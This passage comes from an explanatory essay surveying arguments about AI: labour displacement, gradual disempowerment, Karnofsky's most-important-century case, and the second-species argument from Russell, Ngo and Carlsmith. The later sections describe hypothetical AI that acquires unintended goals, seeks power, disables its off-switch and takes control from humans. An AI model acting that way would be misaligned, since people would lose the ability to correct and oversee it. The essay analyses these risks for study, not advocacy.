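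As computing grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but the fall could be slow. Suppose that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, which is within the range Restrepo uses. Eight billion people would then perform 8×10^25 calculations a second. He puts the world's present computing capacity at 10^21, so it would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match all those brains. If capacity doubled every ten months, that would take roughly 14 years. AI could therefore learn every job well before labour's share collapsed.

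The transition would be gradual if computing power is the scarce input, because workers would leave each task slowly as it became worth automating. If computing power is plentiful and AI lacks only the right methods, each breakthrough can remove a whole category of work at once. Workers whose skills machines could not yet copy would then earn a high wage premium, but lose it suddenly once machines could do their work.

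Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a representative group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result because the starting points differ. Restrepo's workers begin with no computers, and labour and computers are the only scarce inputs in his model. This matches the row of the first table in which machines do nothing and the wage is 1. Today's workers already earn far more than they could without machines, and the proof does not rule out their losing that gain. As Restrepo acknowledges, the proof also fails if production needs other scarce resources, because workers in the zone would have to bid for them against the AI economy. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy.

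### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about automation with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A country gains from trade even with a partner that makes everything more efficiently, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. On this view, humans will always have something to offer AI. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version in which people are as weak as ants beside a superintelligent AI, but it still gains from trading with them because it has other things to do.

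A small example shows how little comparative advantage guarantees workers. Suppose that in an hour a machine can complete 20 tax returns or mark 10 essays, while a person can complete 1 return or mark 5 essays. The machine is faster at both jobs, but the person has a comparative advantage in marking. If only one machine existed, it would be used for tax returns and people would mark the essays. If schools paid $10 an essay, a person would earn $50 an hour.

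If anyone can run as many machines as they like for $2 an hour each, machines will mark essays too, at 20 cents each, and a person who marks five an hour will earn $1. This is more than the 10 cents she could earn from a tax return, so the principle holds and she still has a job, but her wage has fallen by 98%. Restrepo makes the same point about Ricardo's theory, which never required both countries to specialise. If one country is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their prices.

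If a worker's dollar still buys five marked essays, she is no poorer in terms of things machines make than if she had produced them herself. But the owners of machines may bid up the price of land and energy, which would make food and housing more expensive. AI workers also don't need to eat, so competition could push pay below what a person needs to live. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes Matthew Barnett's guess that there is roughly a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and two in three before 2125. These are one economist's judgements, but comparative advantage doesn't rule such wages out.

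### The evidence from payrolls

Nothing like full substitution has happened yet. The most detailed evidence comes from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its data to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could affect, then compares each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

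Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of general job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the two exposed groups 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

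Firms have mainly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing people or cutting base pay. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where records of Claude use, from Anthropic, show people having AI do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. Employment has also fallen for young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while it has risen for older workers in jobs that depend on experience.

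That pattern fits the theory, but other causes could produce some of it. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains after they account for each occupation's exposure to interest rates. Remote work, which the economists Lambert and Schindler have studied, may also contribute. Many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, where beginners may be harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this using Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work by occupation, and the gap persisted.

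Education complicates the finding more, because the gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of schooling. Something else may be hurting graduates, or AI may be replacing what graduates learn. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to modelling choices. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

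Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Their agreement supports the finding, but the timing makes it harder to attribute the effects to AI, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. There is good evidence that young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind, but only suggestive evidence that AI is responsible. We can't infer much from this evidence about whether wages will eventually collapse, since early automation would look much the same under Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario as on the way to AGI.

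### From lost wages to lost influence

A worker's wage determines what they can buy, while labour's share of income roughly indicates how much the economy would lose if workers stopped working, and so how much influence they have. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, but that in a world with AGI nobody would miss them. Under his assumptions, people could be richer than before and still have almost no bargaining power.

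Drago and Laine build their political argument on that loss, comparing AI to oil. A government that relies on oil revenue has less need for educated, productive taxpayers, and many such governments have neglected their citizens, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power. AI that replaced workers would remove much of the first reason. Governments would gain less from funding schools and hospitals, and firms would have little reason to pay salaries.

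Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors first and then replace staff from the bottom up, perhaps eventually including the chief executive. The fall in hiring in the ADP data matches only the first step so far. They also claim that Korinek and Suh's model shows wages plummeting "by default", which is too strong because wages keep rising in one of the model's four scenarios and recover in another.

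Drago and Laine also argue that AI could reduce social mobility. Today a rich investor still has to find talented people and persuade them to help, which gives outsiders a way to rise. They would lose it if anyone with enough money could buy copies of the best AI researcher or entrepreneur. Those who owned capital when the machines arrived could then keep their advantage permanently. In Drago and Laine's best case, society would resemble a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well on shared wealth but few can change anything. In a worse case, a small hereditary class would hold almost unchecked power.

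In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument, in which even the owners may lose control. They observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve people reasonably well, partly because of deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. Its importance is easy to miss because it has always existed.

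Governments have needed citizens to staff the economy, pay taxes and fight wars. Even a dictator today needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, which they can refuse to do. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave rulers a reason to expand schooling and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education helped bring about democracy. A state that taxed AI companies and relied on machines for its army would have less reason to make such concessions.

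Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, a belief harmful to humans could keep spreading.

As people lose wages and political influence, each loss can make the other worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, which makes it harder for voters to protect jobs. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Humans could lose control this way even if no AI or executive intended it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain comfortable but have little influence, and a more extreme one in which they cannot afford land, energy or food even though the economy is booming. They consider a permanent loss of influence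 an existential catastrophe in either case.

These scenarios assume that AI keeps improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while important jobs still needed people, workers would keep some of their leverage.

AI Impacts lists a related argument called "loss of control via inferiority". In this argument, if AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people will hand most decisions to it and lose control of the future, which will probably go badly for them. Unlike the argument about wages, this could apply to someone who lives on investments and has never had a job. But people can delegate decisions without losing control. AI Impacts points out that people already use software that is far superior to them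 and makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app still chooses the destination. The argument is incomplete without a reason why people could not take decisions back, such as competition that puts anyone who does at a disadvantage.

### Taxes, property, votes and loyal machines

Governments could share the gains from AI, and enough growth would make this affordable. Labour receives about 60% of income in the United States, so if output grew sixfold, 10% of it would match everything workers earn now. Drago and Laine respond that the jobs may go first, because the very fast growth needed to fund a generous basic income may have to wait for capable robots. Governments are also unlikely to extend such payments to foreigners, which would leave people in countries without AI companies worse off. Drago and Laine add that large reductions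 in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues rather than deliberate policy. Being able to afford the payments would also not give those in power a reason to keep making them.

Property rights offer another protection. Many people own houses, pensions or shares, and could live on the returns without working, as retired people do. Restrepo notes that people as a group own land and other scarce resources, which could become more valuable in an AI economy. But ownership is very unequal, and those who own nothing would have no wages to save. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property and revoked rights even when they needed their citizens' cooperation.

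Votes are a stronger reply, because people have them whether or not their work is needed. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly neither work nor serve in the army, and governments still spend heavily on them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have shared in the wealth. These cases show that institutions can protect people whose labour a state does not need. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway still needs its people to run the country. Neither case shows what would happen if almost the whole population became economically unnecessary at once. The political argument is therefore less secure than the economic one. Machines could remove an important reason for governments to serve people, but governments might still do so because of law, habit and elections.

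AI Impacts suggests that AI itself could also help, if people tracked which systems deserve trust and made those systems compete for users, much as companies compete for customers. An AI that served its user's interests might check a contract, expose a misleading political campaign or manage savings better than a bank would. Drago and Laine want developers to build systems of this kind. But companies compete for customers because customers have money, and most people get theirs from wages. If people lost their wages and had no other secure income, the most capable assistants would serve only those who could still pay for them.

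## The most-important-century argument: automated research and the long-run future

People who lost their wages and influence to machines might never regain them, and their children would inherit the loss. Karnofsky's *“Most Important Century” Series* (2021) covers a much longer period, arguing that the events of one century could shape a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he says he could point to many reports on the subject but none that set out the whole argument. The series starts with what civilisation might eventually become, then explains how AI could bring that future much closer.

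### A civilisation across the galaxy

A technologically mature civilisation, as Karnofsky describes it, could send spacecraft to other stars, mine materials there, and build robots, computers and settlements that ran on starlight. Reaching the outer edge of the galaxy would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of an existing fast spacecraft, but he thinks it would actually take far less time.

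He accepts that this may never happen. Settling other planets could prove impossible, people could decide against it, or humanity could die out first. He puts the combined chance of such outcomes above 50%, and claims only that nobody can confidently rule out a galactic civilisation. He also points out that if misaligned AI destroyed humanity, the AI might spread through the galaxy instead.

The galaxy appears to be empty, which is puzzling if planets often produce civilisations able to cross it. Karnofsky favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that humanity has already taken the hardest steps. The galaxy would also appear empty if civilisations were common but always destroyed themselves early. He says signs of intelligent life elsewhere would count heavily against his view, because whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably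 stop us too.

### Digital people and stable societies

Karnofsky describes a world of digital people to make this future easier to imagine. A digital person is a computer simulation of a person, detailed enough to respond to everything as that person would. His example is the American footballer Jerry Rice, who appeared as a crude figure in a 1997 video game and became more lifelike in later ones. If designers kept improving the simulation until it could give interviews, joke with its children and file a tax return as the real Rice would, they would have made a digital person.

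A digital person could answer emails from a virtual office or operate a robot body. Whoever controlled the software could copy it, run it faster or slower, and return it to an earlier state. A digital scientist could make hundreds of copies of herself, have each try a different approach to a problem, and keep the most successful. She could also test whether meditation suited her by comparing a copy that had meditated for several years with one that had not.

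Nobody can make a digital person today. Karnofsky guesses that existing computers might be fast enough, but neuroscientists cannot yet observe a brain's activity in enough detail to imitate it. He expects digital people in the next few decades only if AI first speeds up research.

The moral stakes depend partly on whether digital people would be conscious. Karnofsky thinks they would be, and supports this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons, one at a time, with electronic devices that send exactly the same signals. Her behaviour stays the same even when no neurons are left, and she never reports that her experience is fading. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue can reply that the same reports do not prove the same experience. But digital people who felt nothing could still do the work and decide what happened to biological humans,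 so most of the argument would still hold, with lower moral stakes.

Digital people matter to the argument mainly because they could make a society very stable. Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies unchanged for ever, but they failed, partly because they died and new generations grew up with different values. They also could not watch everyone, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. In a digital society, nobody would need to age or die, and the few resources it required could last for billions of years. Whoever controlled the server could see everything that happened on it.

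That person could also program the server to prevent change. If citizens tried to remove a digital dictator, the server could return everyone to the day before the attempt. Multiple copies of the program would let it correct accidental errors. Outsiders could still destroy the server, but it might be light years from anyone who wanted to. Karnofsky finds this frightening, though he notes that the same methods could permanently protect human rights.

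He adds that over a long period an open society would have many chances to close itself, while a closed one might never reopen. He admits that his case for lock-in is thin, and that competition between societies could keep things changing whatever technology they had.

### How AI could restore an old feedback loop

Karnofsky explains why a galactic civilisation could come much sooner than most people expect by using the Duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of a person. Much of the economy depends on a few people with scarce skills. If the biochemist Jennifer Doudna could copy herself, some copies could follow up every idea she had no time for, and others could become physicists or computer scientists.

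The larger effect would come from a feedback loop between people and ideas. In one of his illustrations, two people live on two units of food, and each has an idea that doubles the harvest. The harvest rises to eight units, which can feed eight people. If each of them has an idea that raises output by half, the harvest becomes

8 × 1.5^8 ≈ 205

This could feed 205 people, who would have 205 ideas. Output grew fourfold in the first round and almost 26-fold in the second, even though each idea added less than before. But if each of the eight people had raised output by only 10%, it would have doubled, and growth would have slowed. The loop therefore accelerates only if the extra people more than make up for good ideas becoming harder to find, as in the growth models behind the labour-substitution argument.

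The loop weakened as birth rates fell, which Karnofsky thinks is why growth stopped accelerating. The eight units of food in the example would then go to two well-fed people, who would have two ideas. AI could restore the loop because a company could spend its profits on running more AI researchers, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

PASTA could be one system or several, and it would not have to be AGI. Karnofsky illustrates how a company might build it with a simple example that he calls wildly impractical. Just as AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, an AI could learn a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", in which it designed experiments and manufacturing processes and human judges scored the results. He thinks companies are more likely to train separate systems to write papers, check them for errors, design equipment and manage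 one another.

Automation would have to be nearly complete, because a few tasks that only people could do might hold back the rest. But it would not have to cover the whole economy. Karnofsky suggests it might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Each would help supply the energy, materials or computing power for further growth.

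PASTA might also have aims of its own. For example, an AI whose successes in training usually brought it more electricity might start to pursue electricity for its own sake. If such systems took control, they could settle the galaxy according to their own aims, and this century would still have shaped the galaxy's future.

In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two in three chance by 2100. He based these figures mainly on estimates of how much computing it would take to match the human brain.

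### The record of past growth

On a graph of world output since 1950, growth looks steady at a few per cent a year. Karnofsky prefers a graph that begins in 5000 BC, which shows very slow growth for thousands of years and then much faster growth. He sees a similar pattern in science. Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* begins in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. That is weaker evidence, since an author knows more about recent discoveries than about ancient ones.

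In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to the long-run growth record. If the pattern continues, the curve reaches infinite output this century. A curve can do this if, for example, each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 800 years, any number of doublings will take less than 1,600 years in total. Karnofsky takes the result to mean that growth would become as fast as physical limits allow.

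The fit depends on figures for periods when nobody measured the world economy. Researchers estimate ancient populations from scattered evidence and then assume how much people produced. Errors in these estimates could make a few sudden jumps look like gradual acceleration. Garfinkel and others question whether the record fits Roodman's pattern, and the debate is unresolved. Karnofsky considers the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

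The main alternative to steady acceleration divides history into phases of growth: very slow before agriculture, somewhat faster from about 10,000 years ago, and much faster since the industrial revolution. The English evidence fits this view fairly well, since the rise in productivity that Bouscasse and colleagues date from about 1600 looks more like the start of a new phase than steady acceleration. But England is only one country, and the new phase may have begun at different times elsewhere.

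If growth comes in phases, another phase could follow. In a 2000 paper, Hanson extrapolated from earlier transitions and concluded that the economy could, within a century, enter a phase in which it doubled every two weeks or less. Even if it doubled only every two years, output would grow about a million-fold in 40 years. However, there have been only two or three such transitions to extrapolate from, and Karnofsky concedes that there is no very strong reason to expect the next one to follow a pattern.

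The data are best for recent decades, and they show no acceleration. The world economy grew by 5 or 6% a year in the mid-1960s and grows by about 3% a year now. It has doubled about three times since the mid-1960s, and on an accelerating curve, growth should have become faster with each doubling.

Slower population growth may explain this, as Karnofsky's account of the feedback loop would suggest. But it also means the old acceleration will not resume by itself. Its return depends on whether AI can do the work that a faster-growing population would have done, which ancient growth figures cannot show. Karnofsky thinks his conclusions would remain about right, though less secure, if the historical pattern turned out to be wrong.

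### Why present growth cannot last

Karnofsky has a separate argument that the world cannot simply go on as it is. If output grows by 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years. Over 10,000 years it grows by a factor of

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10^86

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support at least 10^16 economies as large as today's. Karnofsky usually works with 8,200 years, over which the economy would grow by a factor of about 3 × 10^70. Even that would require several of today's economies per atom, and nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time to use atoms elsewhere. He also cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would equal the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

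Economic growth doesn't always require more material, since people can make better music or medicine from the same atoms. Karnofsky replies with a deliberately extreme case. Suppose the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy was a person who enjoyed a whole year of such seconds. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so total output would be about 3 × 10^77 times today's. (Karnofsky's figure is ten times higher because he miscounts the seconds in a year.) Growth of 2% a year would reach this level in about 9,000 years, and output would have to rise even higher for growth to continue.

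The calculation is good evidence that growth must eventually slow down. It also shows that the present is unusual. Growth at this rate can last for only about 80 more centuries, so Karnofsky concludes that the twenty-first will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries ever.

The limit on atoms does not imply that growth will speed up before it ends. Growth could fade over the next 500 years, or continue at 2% until the year 4000 and then stop, without coming near the limit. A war or pandemic could also end it. Karnofsky recognises stagnation and collapse as possible futures, and he takes an explosion seriously because of the earlier acceleration and the prospect of AI. The limit does imply that an explosion would have to be short. If output doubled every year, it would reach the limit within about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, within about 20 years.

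### What "most important" means

Karnofsky uses "most important century" in two senses. The first concerns humanity. People as we know them could stop being the main force in world events this century, and the century would be their best chance to influence what replaced them. The second concerns all intelligent life in the galaxy. This century, some group or AI could lock in the values of a civilisation that would last for billions of years.

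If AI like PASTA arrives this century, he thinks the claim about humanity has at least a 50% chance of being true and the claim about the galaxy at least 25%. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at two in three, and multiplying by that gives minimums of about 33% and 17%. He therefore considers transformative AI much more likely to arrive than his title is to be literally true.

The twenty-first century could be the most important for humanity even if later centuries matter more to someone else. Karnofsky observes that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been one in which humans began to emerge. The claim that this century is the most important for the galaxy is harder to defend, because AI might be only one of many equally large changes. A technology invented in 2500, for example, might alter civilisation even more.

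He answers that history could speed up. Someone living through the Scientific Revolution might have thought they were in the most important millennium, while a digital person in 2080 might think they were in the most important decade. If AI brought about many centuries of change in a few decades, several later revolutions could happen before 2100. This possibility makes the claim about the galaxy more plausible, but nobody knows how many large changes remain or how close together they would come.

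### Is the claim too vague to test?

Some readers have objected that the argument never defines importance clearly enough to compare, for example, the twenty-first century with the sixteenth. The claim that this century "could be the most important" is also compatible with almost any probability, at least until Karnofsky supplies numbers, so readers may agree with the general sentiment while disagreeing with every precise version of it.

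Karnofsky makes his position still less definite by writing that he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a wake-up call, and that his general idea would be right even if the literal claim were false. He also argues that, in the history of the galaxy, it makes little difference whether expansion begins this century or 100,000 years from now. This supports the view that we live near the beginning of something very large, but not the claim that this particular century is the most important, because 100,000 years is 1,000 centuries.

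One could define a century's importance precisely as how much the value of the whole future depends on what happens during it. This would make the claim clear, although nobody could measure the quantity.

The best reply is that the main parts of the argument can be tested separately. By 2100, people will be able to check whether AI can do all the work research needs and whether growth has exceeded 30% a year. Those claims matter most for decisions now. A government preparing for much faster research does not need to know whether the twenty-sixth century will be more important than this one. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky says his claim is also about whether people now can find helpful actions, which he calls a "big 'if'".

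This reply successfully defends the claims about AI and growth, but it does much less for the claim about the galaxy, because evidence on whether a civilisation's values stayed fixed would take billions of years to arrive. Anyone who relies on the testable parts should therefore argue for preparing for very large changes, without insisting that no other century will matter as much.

### A century of progress in a decade

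The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a more measurable version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At the usual rate in their model, productivity rises by 1.25% a year and reaches about three and a half times its starting level after a century. For the same growth in ten years, it would have to rise by about 13% a year.

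"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" asks readers to imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. On this timeline, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote of the real crisis that if the government had needed to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a much riskier course.

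If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course at a faster pace. But people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through an ordinary century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their case depends on how quickly AI's contribution to research could grow. In March 2025 they estimated that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many AI workers each year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI's fast growth makes little difference to total research effort while AI contributes only a small part of it, but once AI contributed as much as all human researchers, it would soon account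 for most research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same equation for ideas as the economists in the labour-substitution debate, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. To make progress ten times faster, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Because ideas would then become harder to find ten times as quickly, effort must go on growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. The total increase over the decade is

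21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten million times over a decade. They assume that training runs have stopped growing by then and that other improvements have slowed. Even so, the increase is far above 620.

Research also needs laboratories and experiments, and extra thinking cannot make a drug trial finish sooner. They therefore give thinking a weight of 70% in research, roughly labour's share of spending on it. If laboratories and physical work did not grow at all, thinking would have to increase about 7,400-fold, and they allow for 10,000-fold. They add that AI could choose better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. Progress in computing or mathematics could also raise the average even if particle physics did not advance.

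The weakest part of the calculation is again the assumption that λ stays constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times as much effort then raises productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times as fast. But research effort would reach that level only at the end of the decade. If it grew steadily, the average pace would be about seven times today's, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas would reduce it further. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their conclusion is no longer clear in this version, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down.

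The future Karnofsky describes requires physical expansion as well as ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fast research to lead to that expansion. They consider a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock and replaces about $250,000 worth of human labour a year. If it costs $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in less than six months, and its owner can use the profits to buy more. Probably only the first robots would pay for themselves this quickly, because the pay for such work would fall as robots became common. But even if expansion were slower, there would be plenty of unused sunlight to power it.

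MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress would force people to make many decisions that would be hard to reverse, about new weapons, AI-backed dictatorship, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They would face some of these decisions before they had trustworthy superintelligent AI to advise them. If technology moved ten times as fast, a treaty on asteroid mining that would normally take two years to negotiate would have to be finished in about ten weeks to be no more out of date than usual. The argument does not depend on digital people, a galactic civilisation or this century being more important than all others.

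## The second-species argument: what human dominance over animals suggests about AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people would have to make decisions at ten times the usual pace, whereas the second-species argument is that people might no longer make the decisions. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, yet they survive only where humans leave them enough forest. People could similarly come to depend on the choices of more capable machines.

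### From Butler to the gorilla problem

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin among the Machines* to a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs were to people. Butler thought the machines would be kind because they would need people to maintain them, but he still urged his readers to destroy every machine. If machines could build and repair one another, they would no longer have that reason to be kind, just as workers lose bargaining power when nobody needs their labour.

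The mathematician Alan Turing reached a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. In a 1951 lecture, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes in *If We Succeed* (2022), Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities and that people should eventually expect them to take control. His wartime colleague I. J. Good added in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

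Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gave the idea its best-known name, the "gorilla problem". About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the line that led to humans. Humans and gorillas share almost 98% of their genes, according to the Taipei Times (2024), but humans now decide what happens to gorillas. Russell asks how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves.

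He doubts that people will solve the problem by refusing to build such machines. He values human-level AI at thousands of trillions of dollars, and much of the progress towards it comes from mathematical ideas that nobody could identify and ban in advance. He therefore tries to work out why better AI might be bad for people, which the gorilla story does not explain.

### Ngo's four claims

*AGI safety from first principles* gives a reason for each of Ngo's four claims. The first is that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, meaning much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives physical reasons to think this is possible. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run through two billion cycles in the same time. Signals travel about a million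 times faster through optical links than along nerves, and a computer can fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. These figures make it unlikely that the human brain is close to the best possible, though they do not show that a machine would think a million times faster, because one thought might take an enormous number of chip cycles.

A common objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity. Russell agrees, noting that a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore expects no single moment when AI overtakes people. In his AXRP interview, Ngo compares intelligence to size, which also has several dimensions. A machine might be taller but narrower than a person, yet some machines are plainly bigger than people. The argument only requires AI to surpass people at the tasks that keep humans in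 control, such as strategy, science and persuasion.

Ngo also claims that these systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. He expects many training environments to reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and some of the resulting goals to broaden outside training. For example, developers might train an AI to increase a shop's profit over a simulated month. If it learnt to value profit in general, it might pursue profit for decades and across many countries.

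He next claims that these goals will conflict with human ones by default, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Russell illustrates the danger with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Similarly, an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible might give everyone tumours to test many treatments at once.

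The AI in Russell's example follows a badly chosen instruction exactly, but *AGI safety from first principles* describes a different failure. Developers score an AI's behaviour during training, which shapes its motives without directly giving it a goal. The AI could earn high scores while learning to pursue something its developers didn't intend, such as the electricity in Karnofsky's example. This might happen even with a perfect instruction, which would prevent Russell's disaster.

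Finally, Ngo claims that misaligned AI would gain control through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. In the AXRP interview he imagines 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers thinking a thousand times faster. In six months they could do 500 years of thinking, although physical experiments would be much harder for them. Whether AI with such an advantage took control would depend on how quickly it improved, how well people understood what it was doing, how tightly they restricted it and how well they cooperated with one another.

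The AI could seek power simply because power would help it achieve some other goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent robot would have a reason to disable its off-switch. Money, computing power and knowledge would also help with almost any goal. This reasoning explains how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to conflict, but it applies only to a system that plans to achieve a goal and cares about little else.

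Ngo is most confident that AI will become much more intelligent than people. Assuming in each case that the argument's earlier claims are true, he is next most confident that misaligned AI would gain control, then that its goals would conflict with ours, and least confident that it would pursue large-scale goals at all. He suspects that he may have imagined AI as too much like a person. The comparison with animals is least helpful on the claim about large-scale goals, because humans succeeded partly through a relentless drive to survive and thrive, as well as through intelligence. Evolution gave them both, but a machine could have the intelligence without the drive.

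### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, reduces the argument to two lines: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic", but often uses it when he has time for only two sentences. His longer version from 2021 has six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. He gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have come true.

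| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how to gain power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
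| Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The overall estimate is the product of the six probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith assigns only a 40% probability to the step about the difficulty of building safe AI, partly because developers might remove most power-seeking by training strongly against it. Tests might also reveal many of the remaining problems before release. He is similarly cautious about the step from serious damage to a complete loss of control. A trillion dollars in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and people might respond to losses on that scale by banning or redesigning the systems responsible. They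 have held back from other technologies, including human cloning, and several countries reduced their use of nuclear power after accidents.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had already warned that the original figure was unstable. When he used low and high values for the individual steps, he got totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

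The breakdown is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. If the first step were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the total would rise only to about 8%. Rapid progress in AI alone therefore does not settle the question, although it could make the later steps more likely by leaving less time to prepare. The larger uncertainties are whether developers can make such AI safe and whether people could stop it after it had caused serious harm.

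### What multiplying the steps can get wrong

A person who multiplies probabilities like this has to estimate each one as if all the earlier steps had happened. By the fifth step, AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage even though developers, governments and insurers had strong reasons to prevent it. This would suggest that the technical problem is hard and that institutions have handled it badly. Someone who still pictures today's world will probably choose too low a figure. Raising both of Carlsmith's 40% estimates to 60% would more than double his total, to about 12%.

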